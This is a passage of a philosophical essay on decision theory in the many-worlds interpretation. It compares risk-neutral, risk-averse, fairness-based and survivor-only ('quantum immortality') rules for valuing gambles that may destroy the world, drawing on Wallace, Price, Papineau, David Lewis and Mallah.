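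A single round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, slightly more than the one Earth already there. After ten rounds, the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.0012. The prize for surviving all ten is 1,024 Earths, so the expected value is about 1.22. A risk-neutral agent therefore prefers ten rounds to none, although it will almost certainly destroy everything. A hundred rounds have an expected value of about 7.2 Earths and a survival chance of about 6 in 10³⁰.

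Cowen was alluding to the St Petersburg paradox, which concerns a coin-tossing game whose prize doubles with every toss. The expected winnings are infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. In his own game, the risk-neutral agent always has a reason to play one more round, but if it never stops, it is certain to lose everything. The square-root agent avoids this by declining the first round, which it values at 0.51 × √2 ≈ 0.72.

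Many worlds does not come up in this exchange, and the willingness to gamble comes entirely from linear utility. The non-interacting universes only provide a place for the second Earth and are not branches of a quantum state. If a quantum event decided each round, 0.0012 would be the weight of the surviving branch, and the rest of the calculation would stay the same.

Risk-neutral reasoning differs from quantum suicide reasoning, although both can lead an agent to accept repeated gambles that will probably kill everyone. If the survival chance falls from 51 to 49 per cent, each round is worth only 0.98 Earths to the risk-neutral agent, so it stops. An agent that counts only surviving branches continues, because it values each round at 2 Earths even when the survival chance is 1 per cent.

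Two years later, Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, paired the exchange with a remark by Judge Lewis Kaplan, who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud that March and called him a man willing to flip a coin on the continued existence of life on Earth. An answer to a hypothetical question in an interview is limited evidence of what someone would do if the choice were real, but it does show that a person can sincerely hold the risk-neutral view and understand its implications.

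### Diminishing returns across all branches

Belief in many worlds can also remove caution in a less familiar way, even from an agent that gives every branch its full Born weight. The square-root agent above took the square root of the good in each branch and then averaged the results. But if all the branches are real, an agent might first add up the good in all of them and then apply diminishing returns to the total, much as someone in a single world might think that a second thriving planet adds less than the first.

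Consider an invented agent of this kind, whose utility is the square root of the weighted total across all branches. If it takes the quantum gamble with a prize of 20, the total will be

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2

This figure is certain because both outcomes occur with known weights. The agent compares √2 ≈ 1.41 with √1 = 1 and accepts. A larger total always has a larger square root, so the agent ranks all such gambles by their totals, exactly as a risk-neutral agent does. Its diminishing returns make no difference because it never faces a risk about the total.

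Suppose instead that the result depends on a fixed fact, such as whether some physical theory is true, and the agent's credence in the favourable answer is 0.1. The gamble then comes out the same way in practically every branch, so the total will be either 20 or 0. The agent values this at 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45 and declines. Someone who believes in one world and has a square-root utility function would value both gambles at 0.45. Believing in many worlds has therefore changed the agent's decision about the quantum gamble, even though the agent counted every branch and weighted each one correctly.

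This agent's choices among quantum gambles satisfy Wallace's axioms, and the theorem assigns it a linear utility function. But Wallace's agent knows the weights, and the theorem doesn't determine how an attitude to known weights should compare with an attitude to unknown facts. Anyone who wants weight to play the whole role of probability will want a weight of 0.1 and a credence of 0.1 to be interchangeable. This agent would need a reason for treating them differently. It could say that a loss in some branches leaves the good in other branches intact, whereas if the fixed fact turns out badly, nothing good is left in any branch. That difference seems a coherent thing to care about, even if few people do.

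The closest published statement of the general point is *Inequality Penalty*, a forum post summarising some of Sean Carroll's thoughts. According to the post, people who care about equality, or are merely risk-averse, should decide differently depending on whether they accept many worlds. For risk aversion, this is true of agents whose diminishing returns apply to all the branches together, but an agent with diminishing returns within each branch makes the same choice either way.

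The refusal to bet on an unknown fact is also less secure than it looks, because a total across all branches would include those that separated long ago. Suppose that they contribute 99 to the total and that the civilisation's own branches contribute 1. If only this civilisation gambles on the unknown fact, the agent compares

0.1 × √119 + 0.9 × √99 ≈ 10.05

with √100 = 10, and accepts. One civilisation's loss hardly affects so large a total, so the agent is close to risk-neutral about it. If the civilisations in the other branches reason in the same way and bet on the same fact, however, they all win or lose together, and the agent declines again.

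Caution can disappear in a similar way without quantum mechanics. Under evidential decision theory, agents treat their own choices as evidence about the rest of the world. In a working paper updated in November 2022, Wilkinson argues that, on plausible empirical assumptions, anyone who applies a risk-averse theory with the probabilities that evidential decision theory prescribes will reach the same moral verdicts as someone who maximises expected value.

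### Fairness between successors

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that many worlds gives people something new to have preferences about. In a single world, only one of the possible outcomes will exist. On Everett's view they all exist, and an agent may care about the set as a whole. Price regards the Born rule as just one way of ranking such sets, and he holds that rationality governs how people act on their preferences, not which preferences they have. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) adds that such preferences would make no sense in a classical world.

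A case from outside quantum mechanics helps show why such preferences need not be confused. In the forum post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. If you want at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine, you should press C. But the value of your receiving vaccine A depends on which vaccine the other one receives. Ordinary decision theory evaluates each possible outcome separately, which is reasonable when only one will exist. When several exist together, the value of one may depend on the others.

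The invented agent with diminishing returns in the total is bolder because it cares about the whole set. Price thinks such concern could just as well make people more cautious. He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg at Bondi Beach and that surgeons offer to replace it with a reversed copy of his left. He accepts, despite a small risk of losing the other leg or dying. He then learns that the clinic will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. This makes him much less happy about the operation, even when he learns that the other ward is in a branch with very low weight.

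In a single world, people accept small risks of terrible outcomes because they are confident that the victim will never exist. On Everett's view, the victim exists however low the weight of the victim's branch. Greaves suggests that there is "less of" a successor in a low-weight branch, but Price cannot see why that should make the successor's welfare matter less. According to Price, Greaves also argued at a 2007 conference that fairness applies between different people, whereas all of an agent's successors are the agent. Price replies that a decision depends on what the agent cares about when making it. Someone who has planned for the happiness of a group of children would not need to change the plan on learning that they would be reincarnated as one of the children.

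Price does not offer a complete rule, but lists some principles that a believer in many worlds might find attractive. One is not to let any successor fall below a baseline to give others modest gains. Another is that unequal good luck is less objectionable than unequal bad luck, so buying a lottery ticket may be acceptable if it costs most successors very little and makes one of them rich.

*One world versus many* (2009) sets out several strategies of this kind. A "Price-Rawlsian", named partly after the political philosopher John Rawls, ranks bets first by how well the worst-off successor does, and so declines the example gamble whatever the prize. A "distribution engineer" values the whole spread of outcomes across branches and may penalise inequality. One simple version subtracts half the average gap between two branches, drawn at random by weight, from the average amount of good. In the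 quantum gamble with a prize of 20, the probability of drawing one destroyed branch and one winning branch is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the average gap is 0.18 × 20 = 3.6. The gamble is therefore worth 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the engineer declines. If the result instead depends on an unknown fact, all the branches turn out alike, so there is no inequality to penalise and the engineer accepts.

Keeping the present world is worth 1 to each of these agents. They value the two kinds of gamble as follows:

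| What the agent values | Quantum gamble, weight 0.1 on 20 | Unknown-fact gamble, credence 0.1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of good, risk-neutral | 2 (accepts) | 2 (accepts) |
| Square root of the good in each branch | 0.45 (declines) | 0.45 (declines) |
| Square root of the total across branches | 1.41 (accepts) | 0.45 (declines) |
| Average good, less half the average gap | 0.2 (declines) | 2 (accepts) |

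### Wallace's reply to Price

Wallace thinks a suitable utility function can provide much of what Price wants. A believer in many worlds who is troubled by the fate of unlucky successors can assign bad outcomes a much lower utility and good outcomes a somewhat lower one, then follow the Born rule as before. Wallace is not inclined to do this himself, and accepts that others may call him callous.

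In the example, an agent with otherwise linear utility could set the value of destruction at −2 instead of 0. The gamble would then be worth 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 20 = 0.2, the same value the distribution engineer gives it. But this agent would also value the unknown-fact gamble at 0.2 and decline it, while the engineer accepts it. Changing the utilities makes an agent more cautious in general, so it doesn't capture a concern about treating successors unequally, which applies only when the winners and losers both exist.

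Price might insist that no successor should ever suffer terribly for the benefit of others, however low the weight of the branch. Wallace answers that this violates continuity. An agent who followed this rule would prefer a large reward to a small one, but would take the small one if pursuing the large one put even the slightest weight on a dire punishment. Wallace considers the physical arguments for continuity "pretty unassailable". Mandolesi is less sure, and points out in the second part of his analysis (2018) that a small disturbance in an Everettian universe can create a completely new world, which is not a small change for someone who cares whether a victim exists at all.

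Wallace concedes that his proof needs continuity mainly to rule out infinite and infinitesimal utilities. If an outcome could be infinitely bad, he says, the Born rule would still apply, although the mathematics would be harder. The agent could only minimise the weight of branches with such an outcome, because nearly every act has some tiny branch in which something terrible happens. When two bets are equally bad for their worst-off successors, the Price-Rawlsian similarly breaks the tie by comparing how much weight those successors have. So even an absolute concern for victims may lead back to ordinary risk reduction. Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, also doubts the common supposition that many worlds calls for extreme caution.

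Price gives another example that neither of Wallace's replies handles easily. Price can leave $1,000 to each of his seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will makes six children better off and none worse off, but many people would think it worse because it is unjust. If the children are successors in seven equally weighted branches, no utility function that depends only on the money in each branch and always favours more of it can rank the equal division higher.

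Wallace could count "$1,000 while the others get more" as a different reward from "$1,000 like everyone else". He allows something similar for a student who prefers physics to history but likes the idea of studying each in a different branch. He also warns that if the value of every outcome depended on how it came about, decision theory could not get started. If the two $1,000 rewards count as the same, the preference for equal shares violates diachronic consistency, as Finkelstein's Egalitarian does, because six of the seven later selves would gladly take the extra $100.

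*One world versus many* calls it "irrational dogma" to label such strategies irrational, because each has a coherent motivation and the axioms only restate a preference for averaging. That seems right for people who care about the whole set of branches, provided the inequality itself matters to them. Somebody who cares only about how each successor fares has no reason to turn down the extra money.

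Fairness also may not count against the example gamble. The legless twin at Bondi wakes up and complains, but the gamble's losers die painlessly and at once. Price's list of attractive principles includes trading "quantity" for "quality", and his example is quantum Russian roulette, in which the unlucky successors die. Someone who accepts that trade can object to leaving a successor legless and still accept the gamble. To call the gamble unfair, they would have to hold that painless destruction harms the people in the branches that end.

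## The argument for counting only the branches where one survives

Price's trade of "quantity" for "quality" still treats the branches that end as a cost. Immortalists give those branches no place in the calculation at all. They usually present this as an answer to the question of what a person should expect, but it leads straight to the survivor-only rule. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

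1. Every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch, so if survival is possible, the agent has a surviving successor.
2. There is no such thing as the experience of being dead.
3. What an agent should expect, or should care about for its own sake, is what its successors will experience.
4. Therefore the branches with no living successor drop out, and the agent should divide its expectations among the rest.

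Weight still matters among the surviving branches. Suppose the winning part of the example gamble contained two results, a world worth 6 with weight 0.08 and a world worth 1 with weight 0.02. The rescaled weights would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the gamble would be worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5, as before.

### Worth nothing, or left out

Counting only the surviving branches is different from giving oblivion a value of 0. A score of 0 seems fair for a destroyed branch, since it contains no experience, good or bad. The example already uses that score, and the Born-weighted agent still declines. The survivor-only agent accepts because it also rescales the weights.

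An agent who scores oblivion at 0 can rank gambles in the opposite order from an agent who leaves oblivion out of the calculation. Suppose gamble A leaves a world worth 4 with a survival weight of 0.9, and gamble B leaves a world worth 5 with a survival weight of 0.1. An agent who scores oblivion at 0 values A at 3.6 and B at 0.5, and so prefers A. An agent who leaves oblivion out values A at 4 and B at 5, and so prefers B, which has nine times the weight of destruction.

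Giving destruction a score of 0 also assumes more than it seems to, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. If we add 10 to every outcome in the example, including destruction, the Born-weighted agent compares 10.5 with 11 and still declines. The decision depends on how far destruction lies below the other outcomes, so giving it any score means ranking it against ways of being alive. Immortalists refuse to make that comparison, so their premises have to show that a branch without successors is not something that can be scored at all. The fact that the branch contains nothing unpleasant doesn't show this.

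### Peter Lewis, David Lewis and Tegmark

The philosopher Peter Lewis (2000), in *What is it like to be Schrodinger's cat?*, directed the argument at the many minds interpretation, a close relative of many worlds in which a conscious observer evolves into several successors who each see one result. Papineau (2003), in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, describes a case in which someone invites you to spend an hour in a box with the cat from Schrödinger's thought experiment. A radioactive atom has an even chance of decaying in that time and filling the box with poison. If you refuse, you face a significant chance of a punishment that is bad but not life-threatening.

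Suppose, using invented numbers, that coming out unharmed is worth 1, being punished 0.4 and dying 0, and that refusing to get in brings an even chance of punishment. Refusing is then worth 0.7. Getting in is worth 0.5 if you count both branches and 1 if you count only your surviving successor.

Peter Lewis concludes that a believer in many-worlds should get in the box with the cat. He accepts that branch weights work like probabilities in other cases, so someone who stays outside and bets on the cat's survival should want better than even odds. But he says that when an observer has successors for only some of the outcomes, the relevant weights cover only those outcomes and have to be "renormalized until they sum to one". He presents this as an absurd consequence of the interpretation, not as advice.

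David Lewis had held a similar view for decades. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* quotes a letter he sent to Peter Lewis in April 2001, in which he traced the idea to a magazine story he read in about 1960. In the story, a company claims to sell travel by matter transmitter, but its machine only duplicates people, and the company kills the originals. David Lewis never thought this very wicked, provided that the killing was not unpleasant. "One surviving branch is good enough," he told Peter Lewis. "Who needs two?" In a draft from 1998, he wrote that he would rather reach Melbourne by such a machine than take a 17-hour flight, since he should anticipate the experiences of the branch that arrives.

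Lewis developed the argument in a lecture in Canberra in June 2001, *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, which appeared in print in 2004, after his death. Believers in many worlds ordinarily expect each outcome in proportion to its intensity, Lewis's word for branch weight. Lewis thought this rule needed correcting when the observer dies in some branches. Nobody should expect the experience of being dead to any degree, he said, "because there is no such experience". The cat should therefore discard the branches where it dies and then divide its expectations among the others by intensity.

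Almost any danger leaves a low-weight branch in which one survives, but the corrected rule does not guarantee that one survives in good health. David Lewis called this consequence terrifying. According to Papineau, he saw it as a reason to wish many worlds false, but not as a reason to believe it false. He did not accept the interpretation himself and, like Peter Lewis, was describing what he thought its believers were committed to.

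Tegmark, who did accept it, gave a different reason for setting the usual probabilities aside. In his version, the experimenter first tries the device on a sandbag, and the leading interpretations all predict that she will hear a random-looking sequence of shots and clicks. He says the standard method for calculating probabilities stops applying once her life is at stake, because probabilities mean nothing to a dead observer. However, she needs the probabilities when she is deciding whether to begin, and she is alive then.

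Two later papers state the rule more formally. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) considers an observer who has been through so many rounds that she is dead in all but one of the resulting worlds. It still gives her survival a subjective probability of 1. Following Peter Lewis, it calculates such probabilities only over worlds in which she exists.

*Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023) calls the idea the "No Death Rule". Under this rule, the observer whose life is at stake has probability 0 of going from alive to dead and probability 1 of staying alive. The Born rule covers everything else, including what that observer sees happen to other people. The paper assumes that the No Death Rule is not part of quantum mechanics and that adding it would violate the Born rule. If so, belief in many worlds is not by itself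 a reason to count only the branches where one survives. Immortalists need to derive the rule from their premises without changing the physics.

### Expecting an end to experience

Both camps agree that being dead is not an experience, but they disagree about what follows from this. In *The Emergent Multiverse*, Wallace objects that if this fact were enough to stop someone expecting death under many-worlds, it should also stop them expecting death in a single world. Nobody can experience being dead there either, yet people rightly expect to die.

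*Expecting Immortality* (2007), a blog post responding to David Lewis, suggests that the argument may go wrong because a person can expect to have no further experiences without expecting an experience of nothing. In the post's example, someone splits in two like an amoeba, and one of the two then dies. If the doomed successor sees death coming, the original person should assign some expectation to seeing it coming and then having no further experiences. The post's conclusion is less certain for a successor who never wakes up, because then there may be nothing to anticipate except the surviving branch.

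If that is so, an agent who had one second of warning in the example gamble would have to expect the doomed branches with their full weight of 0.9, but could ignore them if there were no warning. The agent would lose everything after that second in both cases, so it is hard to see why the second should matter so much.

People have long argued that death is harmless because nobody experiences it. *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, a defence of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, reasons that a person can experience a state of affairs only if it begins before their death. Being dead does not, so nobody can experience it, and it is therefore not bad for the person who is dead. The paper adds that being dead may still be bad for others and that dying may be bad for the person who dies. This reasoning does not involve branches, so if it justified ignoring the risk of death, it would do so for everyone,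 whatever they thought about quantum mechanics.

Papineau makes the same point against the idea that only experiences have value, and he also rejects the idea itself. He says it makes sense to want one's secret garden to flourish after one's death, even if no conscious being will ever enjoy it. And if an outcome is valuable because it contains one's future experiences, an outcome without them is worse by comparison, even if it contains nothing bad, so one has a reason to avoid it.

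*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* agrees that the value of experience can't support immortalism by itself, because immortalism would then have nothing to do with many worlds. But it argues that Wallace's objection leaves out a difference between the two cases. In a single world, a person's experience may stop, whereas on many worlds there is certain to be a survivor. The person's psychological life therefore continues unbroken, and they have merely failed to split in two.

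This reply relies mostly on the guarantee that someone survives. Someone who faces an even chance of death in a single world can also ask what they will experience if they live, and the answer will be the same as the immortalist's. Many worlds adds a guarantee that somebody will have that experience, but this leaves open whether a certain survivor in a branch of weight 0.1 is any better than a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

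### Branches with nobody in them

If the destroyed branches did not exist, we could leave them out of the count without any argument about value. Papineau considers this possibility because some supporters of many minds think the quantum state has no natural division into branches until conscious minds pick one out. He compares such a mind to a spotlight that lights up part of the future as a definite course of events. On this view, a future in which nobody has any experiences is not a branch.

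In the one-person case, bystanders would still have experiences in the branches where the person dies, so those branches could still count. Papineau notes that the difficulty would remain for branches in which no beings have experiences. He says it would not be very reassuring if the theory implied that you should stay out of the box but that there was no danger in an action that would probably end all sentient life. The example gamble is such an action, so on this view the agent should accept it.

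Peter Lewis can't rely on this idea, because he says his argument also applies to interpretations that divide the quantum state without involving minds. Someone who accepts the current Everett interpretation can't rely on it either, because decoherence separates branches whether or not anybody is watching, so branches in which everyone has died still exist.

### Rescaling the weights too early

If the destroyed branches exist, we have to decide whether they count. Papineau thinks Peter Lewis assumes an answer without arguing for it. Lewis takes the many-minds view to imply that people should weigh only the good and bad outcomes for their successors. Papineau says a believer in many minds could just as well weigh outcomes whether or not a successor is there to experience them. Someone who does this will make the same choices as a believer in a single world, including choices about life and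 death.

Papineau then asks whether rescaling the probabilities could justify Lewis's version. A rational agent's expectations should match the objective probabilities, which for him are the weights relative to the agent's branch at the time of the decision. In the example gamble, survival has a weight of 0.1 at that time. The survivor will later be on a branch where survival has a weight of 1, and can then be certain of having survived. Papineau calls it premature renormalization to use the figure of 1 beforehand.

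An ordinary measurement shows why the later figure doesn't justify certainty beforehand. After a woman has seen that an atom is spin up, that result has a weight of 1 relative to her branch, but nobody concludes that she should have been certain of it before she looked. An immortalist will answer that she also had a successor who saw spin down, whereas a person has no successor in a branch where they die. But that answer assumes that only successors' experiences count, which is the premise that rescaling was meant to support.

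*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that many worlds contains no objective probabilities, only weights, since every outcome occurs. The dispute is over how an agent should turn those weights into expectations. This is a fair criticism of Papineau's wording, but his argument does not need the word "probability". Peter Lewis already uses the weights at the time of choice for every bet in which nobody dies, so he needs a reason to use different weights when somebody might die.

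In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, Papineau (2004) similarly complains that Lewis modifies the intensity rule for cases of life and death without giving believers a motive to accept the change. Lewis takes the rule to be about what someone will experience next, but Papineau thinks it should be about what will happen next, experienced or not. Deutsch has also said that ignoring the histories in which the decision-maker is absent requires an additional assumption, which he guesses is false.

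In his earlier paper, Papineau also suggests that if many worlds implied that people should ignore the risk of death, that would count against the theory. His reason is that evolution has made us avoid death, presumably because doing so served our ancestors' interests. This argument seems weaker than his others, because natural selection favours creatures that leave many descendants in high-weight branches, and an immortalist can deny that leaving them was ever in those creatures' own interest.

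### One successor's gain and another's loss

Sean Carroll discusses quantum suicide in his 2019 book *Something Deeply Hidden*. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, he holds that the prospect of sudden oblivion upsets many of us in itself, apart from the grief it would cause. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the branches in which we die are as real as the ones in which we live, so we have no reason to discount them.

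Carroll also compares dying on some branches to losing a bet. If you lose a dollar on an even bet, you get little comfort from knowing that a version of you on another branch has won a million. After the branching you are two different people, and the other person's winnings do not repay your loss. Likewise, Carroll says, the existence of survivors does not compensate the versions of you who die.

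The comparison works best when the loser survives to notice the loss. If death comes at the moment of branching, no separate person ever exists on the doomed branch to want compensation. Carroll also can't mean that gains on some branches never justify losses on others, because the Born-weighted rule allows an ordinary bet when what some successors win outweighs what others lose. His stronger reason is that the person choosing, who is alive and can expect both futures, does not want to be missing from one of them.

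### How much experience is left

Mallah gives an account of what the survivor-only calculation leaves out. He distinguishes the amount of consciousness that sees an outcome, which he calls its measure, from the outcome's effective probability:

effective probability = (measure that sees the outcome) / (total measure)

In ordinary experiments, the total measure stays the same, so an outcome's measure and its effective probability rise and fall together. When people die, the total falls. Suppose the agent in the example gamble starts with a measure of 1 and ends with 0.1, all of it in the winning world. The effective probability of being in that world is then 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, but the measure there is no greater than it would have been if the losers had lived. Mallah thinks immortalists notice the ratio and overlook the fall in the total, which is for all practical purposes the same as a chance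 of dying.

Mallah illustrates this with a universe so large that many planets hold exact copies of one person. Every copy plays Russian roulette with an ordinary revolver, and half of them die. If the losers took several minutes to die, everyone would agree that playing had been a bad idea. The winners gain nothing from those deaths, since no consciousness jumps to them from the other planets. If the losers die instantly instead, the winners end up in the same physical state as they would after the slow deaths, so he concludes that the result is no better.

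The example also shows how many worlds differs from the story that impressed David Lewis. Mallah says people need not fear vanishing if a copy of them appears elsewhere at the same moment. The company with the duplicator makes one new person for each one it kills, so the total stays at one. A quantum gamble makes no extra people to replace those it kills. A traveller could therefore accept Lewis's trip to Melbourne but decline to get into the box.

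The philosopher Paul Tappenden replied to Papineau in 2004 that when death is at stake, a person's expectations may not match the weights of the branches. Mallah takes this to mean that the total amount of a person's consciousness stays constant, so that the survivors' share grows when others die. But events on one branch don't physically affect another, and he sees no reason why a death on one should add consciousness to the rest. He also rejects the idea that the amount doesn't matter as long as some is left. Even shortly after the Big Bang, there was some tiny amplitude for any arrangement of particles, including a person's brain. If tiny amounts were enough, he argues, we should not expect a typical person to be a product of evolution.

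Mallah assumes that the measure of consciousness on a branch is proportional to the branch's weight. Someone could deny this, since a person on a low-weight branch feels just as alive as anyone else. Even if there is less consciousness on such a branch, that is a reason only for an agent who cares about the amount. Mallah recommends adding up measure times quality of life, which gives the example gamble 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, but he admits that no utility function is correct or incorrect. As evidence that immortalists share his values, he reports asking them whether they would rather extend their lives by reliving exactly the same moments or die. He concluded every time that they wanted a greater total amount of experience. An opponent's report of informal conversations is weak evidence, though the question is a good test of whether someone cares about the amount.

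### The case for leaving the branches out

The fullest recent answer to these objections is *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*. It considers only ideal cases, in which death comes at the moment of branching. If death came later, no successor would have reason to be sure that they were not already doomed.

The paper argues that "What should I expect?" can mean two things. If it means "What should I expect to happen?", the Born rule gives the right answer, even about one's own death. It can also mean "In which futures should I expect to find myself?", which the paper treats as a conditional question about what a successor should expect to experience, given that there will be one. Branches with no successor are irrelevant to this second question, so leaving them out does not conflict with the Born rule. The No Death Rule assumes the opposite and presents immortality as an exception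 to the Born rule.

The paper compares counting only the branches where one survives with asking what sort of home you could provide if you had a child. Where you would live and what you would earn without a child don't affect the answer, so you leave the childless futures out rather than giving them a low score.

That seems right about what the child's home would be like. But someone deciding whether to have a child must also consider the life they would have without one. An agent facing the example gamble is in a similar position, because its choice affects how much of the future contains a successor. The answer to the conditional question is that the agent's survivors will live in a world worth 5, but the agent still has to decide whether that answer alone should determine its choice.

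The paper acknowledges that this is a question about values. Papineau had described immortalists as considering only what is good or bad for their living successors. His secret garden example is a good objection to that position, so the paper limits the immortalist's claim to value that agents draw from their own experience. Immortalists may still care about their gardens and families in the ordinary way. In the example gamble, someone who wants other people's lives to continue would give the end of those lives its full weight of 0.9, whatever they thought about their own.

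The paper argues that, within this narrower area, the Deutsch–Wallace theorem cannot settle who is right. The theorem covers how an agent should choose once it has a list of possible rewards. An immortalist denies that oblivion belongs on a list of rewards that come from one's own experience, so the proof "begins too late" to resolve the dispute. Wallace himself admits that he has no conclusive refutation, because death is so philosophically complicated. But he does say that an agent who prefers certain life to certain death must also prefer life on high-weight branches and death on low-weight ones to the reverse. This creates some difficulty for immortalists, because anyone who would give something up to avoid certain destruction has already compared destruction with being alive, and needs to explain why that comparison no longer applies when they survive on one low-weight branch.

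### What rejecting the argument might cost

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* claims that anyone who calls the immortalist mistaken must believe either in further facts about personal identity or in facts about which values are rational. Its argument targets what it calls austere believers in many worlds, who accept the quantum state and would like to accept little else. The paper counts Carroll and Wallace among them, and perhaps Papineau. It concedes that the argument may not trouble people who are happy to believe in either kind of fact.

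The argument about identity depends on what happens to a person who divides. The paper considers three accounts.

Derek Parfit held that once we know all the physical and psychological facts, there is nothing more to discover about which successor is really the original person. Every successor who is psychologically continuous with that person has an equal claim to be the original.

Theodore Sider treats "I" as the name of a person at a moment. That momentary person is related to each later successor in a way that the successors are not related to each other. Someone about to measure a spin can therefore truly say both "I will see up" and "I will see down".

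David Lewis held that there were two people all along, exactly alike until the measurement and different after it, so each has only one future. Before the measurement, neither can tell which of the two they are.

On Lewis's account, someone facing the example gamble can fear being someone who is about to die. The weight of 0.1 can then serve as the probability of being a survivor, as Papineau's argument about rescaling requires. But the account depends on a fact about who the person is that no observation could reveal before the gamble. Carroll has said he does not believe in "some mystical essence" of that kind. On Parfit's or Sider's account, there is no such fact to be uncertain about, and the only successor is the one who wins the prize.

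However, accepting Lewis's account of identity does not commit anyone to fearing the gamble, since Lewis himself thought that one surviving branch was good enough. Mortalists don't have to accept his account either. Greaves's case for caring about branches by weight starts from Parfit's account, and Mallah does without any lasting personal identity. Both see the loss as a matter of how little of the future contains a successor, so they need no hidden fact about which successor is the real one.

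The remaining problem for mortalists concerns values. A mortalist who says that everyone must count all the branches has to explain why other utility functions are irrational. The paper considers the reply that immortalists will often fail to achieve their goals, since most goals require survival. It answers that this reply begs the question by measuring success across all branches, when an immortalist wants only to survive on some. It also argues that a new axiom to exclude immortalists would be arbitrary, and hard to support when a prominent believer like Tegmark considers their view rational. Tegmark is a poor example, since he had given up the view by 2014.

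The same problem arises for the immortalist. The third premise is about what an agent *should* expect or care about, and if there are no facts about which values are rational, that premise can't bind anyone either. The paper largely accepts this. It concludes that if its opponents won't accept either consequence, there is no fact of the matter. It then recommends immortalism as the attitude people would find easier to live with, and uses a story about dangerous reactors to support this. Its argument therefore defends immortalists against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't show that anyone who believes in many worlds must become an immortalist, so Carroll can still care about the branches in which he is dead without making a mistake.

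The dispute is over the third premise, that only what an agent's successors experience matters for the agent's own sake. The first premise is part of believing in many worlds, and mortalists accept the second. Once both camps agree on which branches will occur and how much each weighs, they also agree about what will happen in the example gamble. They disagree about whether the agent has any reason of its own to mind that branches with a weight of 0.9 will contain nobody.

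## Rules that ignore branch weight, and a test of consistency

The survivor-only rule ignores the weights of the destroyed branches but keeps those of the surviving ones. An agent could instead ignore weight altogether, reasoning that nobody can feel how much weight their own branch has. Such an agent may also accept the example gamble, but it faces different problems from the survivor-only agent.

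### Counting branches

The simplest of these rules gives every branch the same importance. The example gamble has one destroyed branch worth 0 and one winning branch worth 5, so the gamble is worth (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5, and the agent accepts. Wallace says people have reinvented this rule innumerable times, and that Graham may have been the first, in 1973. The usual argument for the rule is that each branch contains a copy of the agent, and no copy can detect its branch's weight or has any reason to care about it. This argument fits the example gamble badly, because the destroyed branch contains no copy. Someone who counted copies instead of branches would find a single copy, in a world worth 5, and would agree with the survivor-only agent.

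Wallace mainly objects that branches have no definite number, but he also shows that branch counting fails in a simplified model where they do. Suppose an agent measures a spin and receives a reward of utility r if it is up. One branch in two has the reward, so the bet is worth r/2. Now suppose that the winner then measures another spin, which changes nobody's reward. Two branches in three now have the reward, so the bet is worth 2r/3. By branching indifference, the winner doesn't care whether the extra measurement happens, so by diachronic consistency the agent shouldn't care beforehand. An agent who counts branches therefore has to give up one of these two principles.

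This would let a civilisation change the value of the example gamble without helping or harming anybody. If the winners measure ten more spins, they will occupy 1,024 branches against one destroyed branch, and the gamble will be worth about 4.995. If a machine left running in the ruins measures the ten spins instead, there will be 1,024 destroyed branches and one winning branch, so the gamble will be worth about 0.005 and the agent will decline it.

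*One world versus many* suggests counting successors by their memories. Someone about to see one of three results can reasonably say she will have three successors, however finely physicists divide the rest of the universe. This would give the count a definite meaning, at least in simple cases. But a winner who measures a second spin and looks at the result becomes two people with different memories, so the two bets are still worth r/2 and 2r/3.

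However, the failure of branch counting may not support the Born rule. Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, argues that even if nobody can count branches, it does not follow that branch weight must determine probabilities. Many worlds may give no probabilities at all. He also thinks that what agents can do in practice has no bearing on whether branching affects probabilities.

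*One world versus many* makes a similar point with a story about simulated universes. Each time the inhabitants press a button, the beings who run the simulation replace their universe with several successors and write an inconspicuous number into each. The inhabitants would like to value all the successors equally, but they don't know how many there are. The numbers add up neatly, so they can value each successor by its number instead. This is the only rule available if they want the importance of an outcome not to depend on how many universes contain it, even though the numbers mean nothing. In another version, the beings run three copies of one outcome and one copy of the other, so a weight of 3/4 reflects a real difference in how many people there are.

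An agent that ignores branch weight treats it as a meaningless number. Mallah treats it like the number of copies, because he thinks a heavier branch contains more consciousness, and "the good of the many outweighs the good of the few". The physics gives the weights but does not determine which view is right.

### The best branch, or one good one

An agent that looks only at its best branch values the example gamble at 5 and accepts, and would do so at any survival weight above zero. Finkelstein's Optimist was an agent of this kind. *One world versus many* describes a more careful version called the future self elitist, who regards mediocre successors as losers. When two bets have the same best outcome, the elitist prefers the one that puts more weight on it. If those weights are also equal, the elitist compares the next best outcomes in the same way, and so on.

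Without these tie-breakers, an agent that cares about its best branch violates diachronic consistency, which requires the earlier agent to prefer an act if one later self prefers it and none of the others objects. Suppose a fair quantum coin leads to a world worth 5 on heads and a world worth 1 on tails, and the people in the tails branch can destroy their world or keep it. Before the toss, the agent is indifferent between these acts, because heads gives it 5 either way. Its later self in the tails branch would rather keep the world, so consistency requires the earlier agent to prefer that too.

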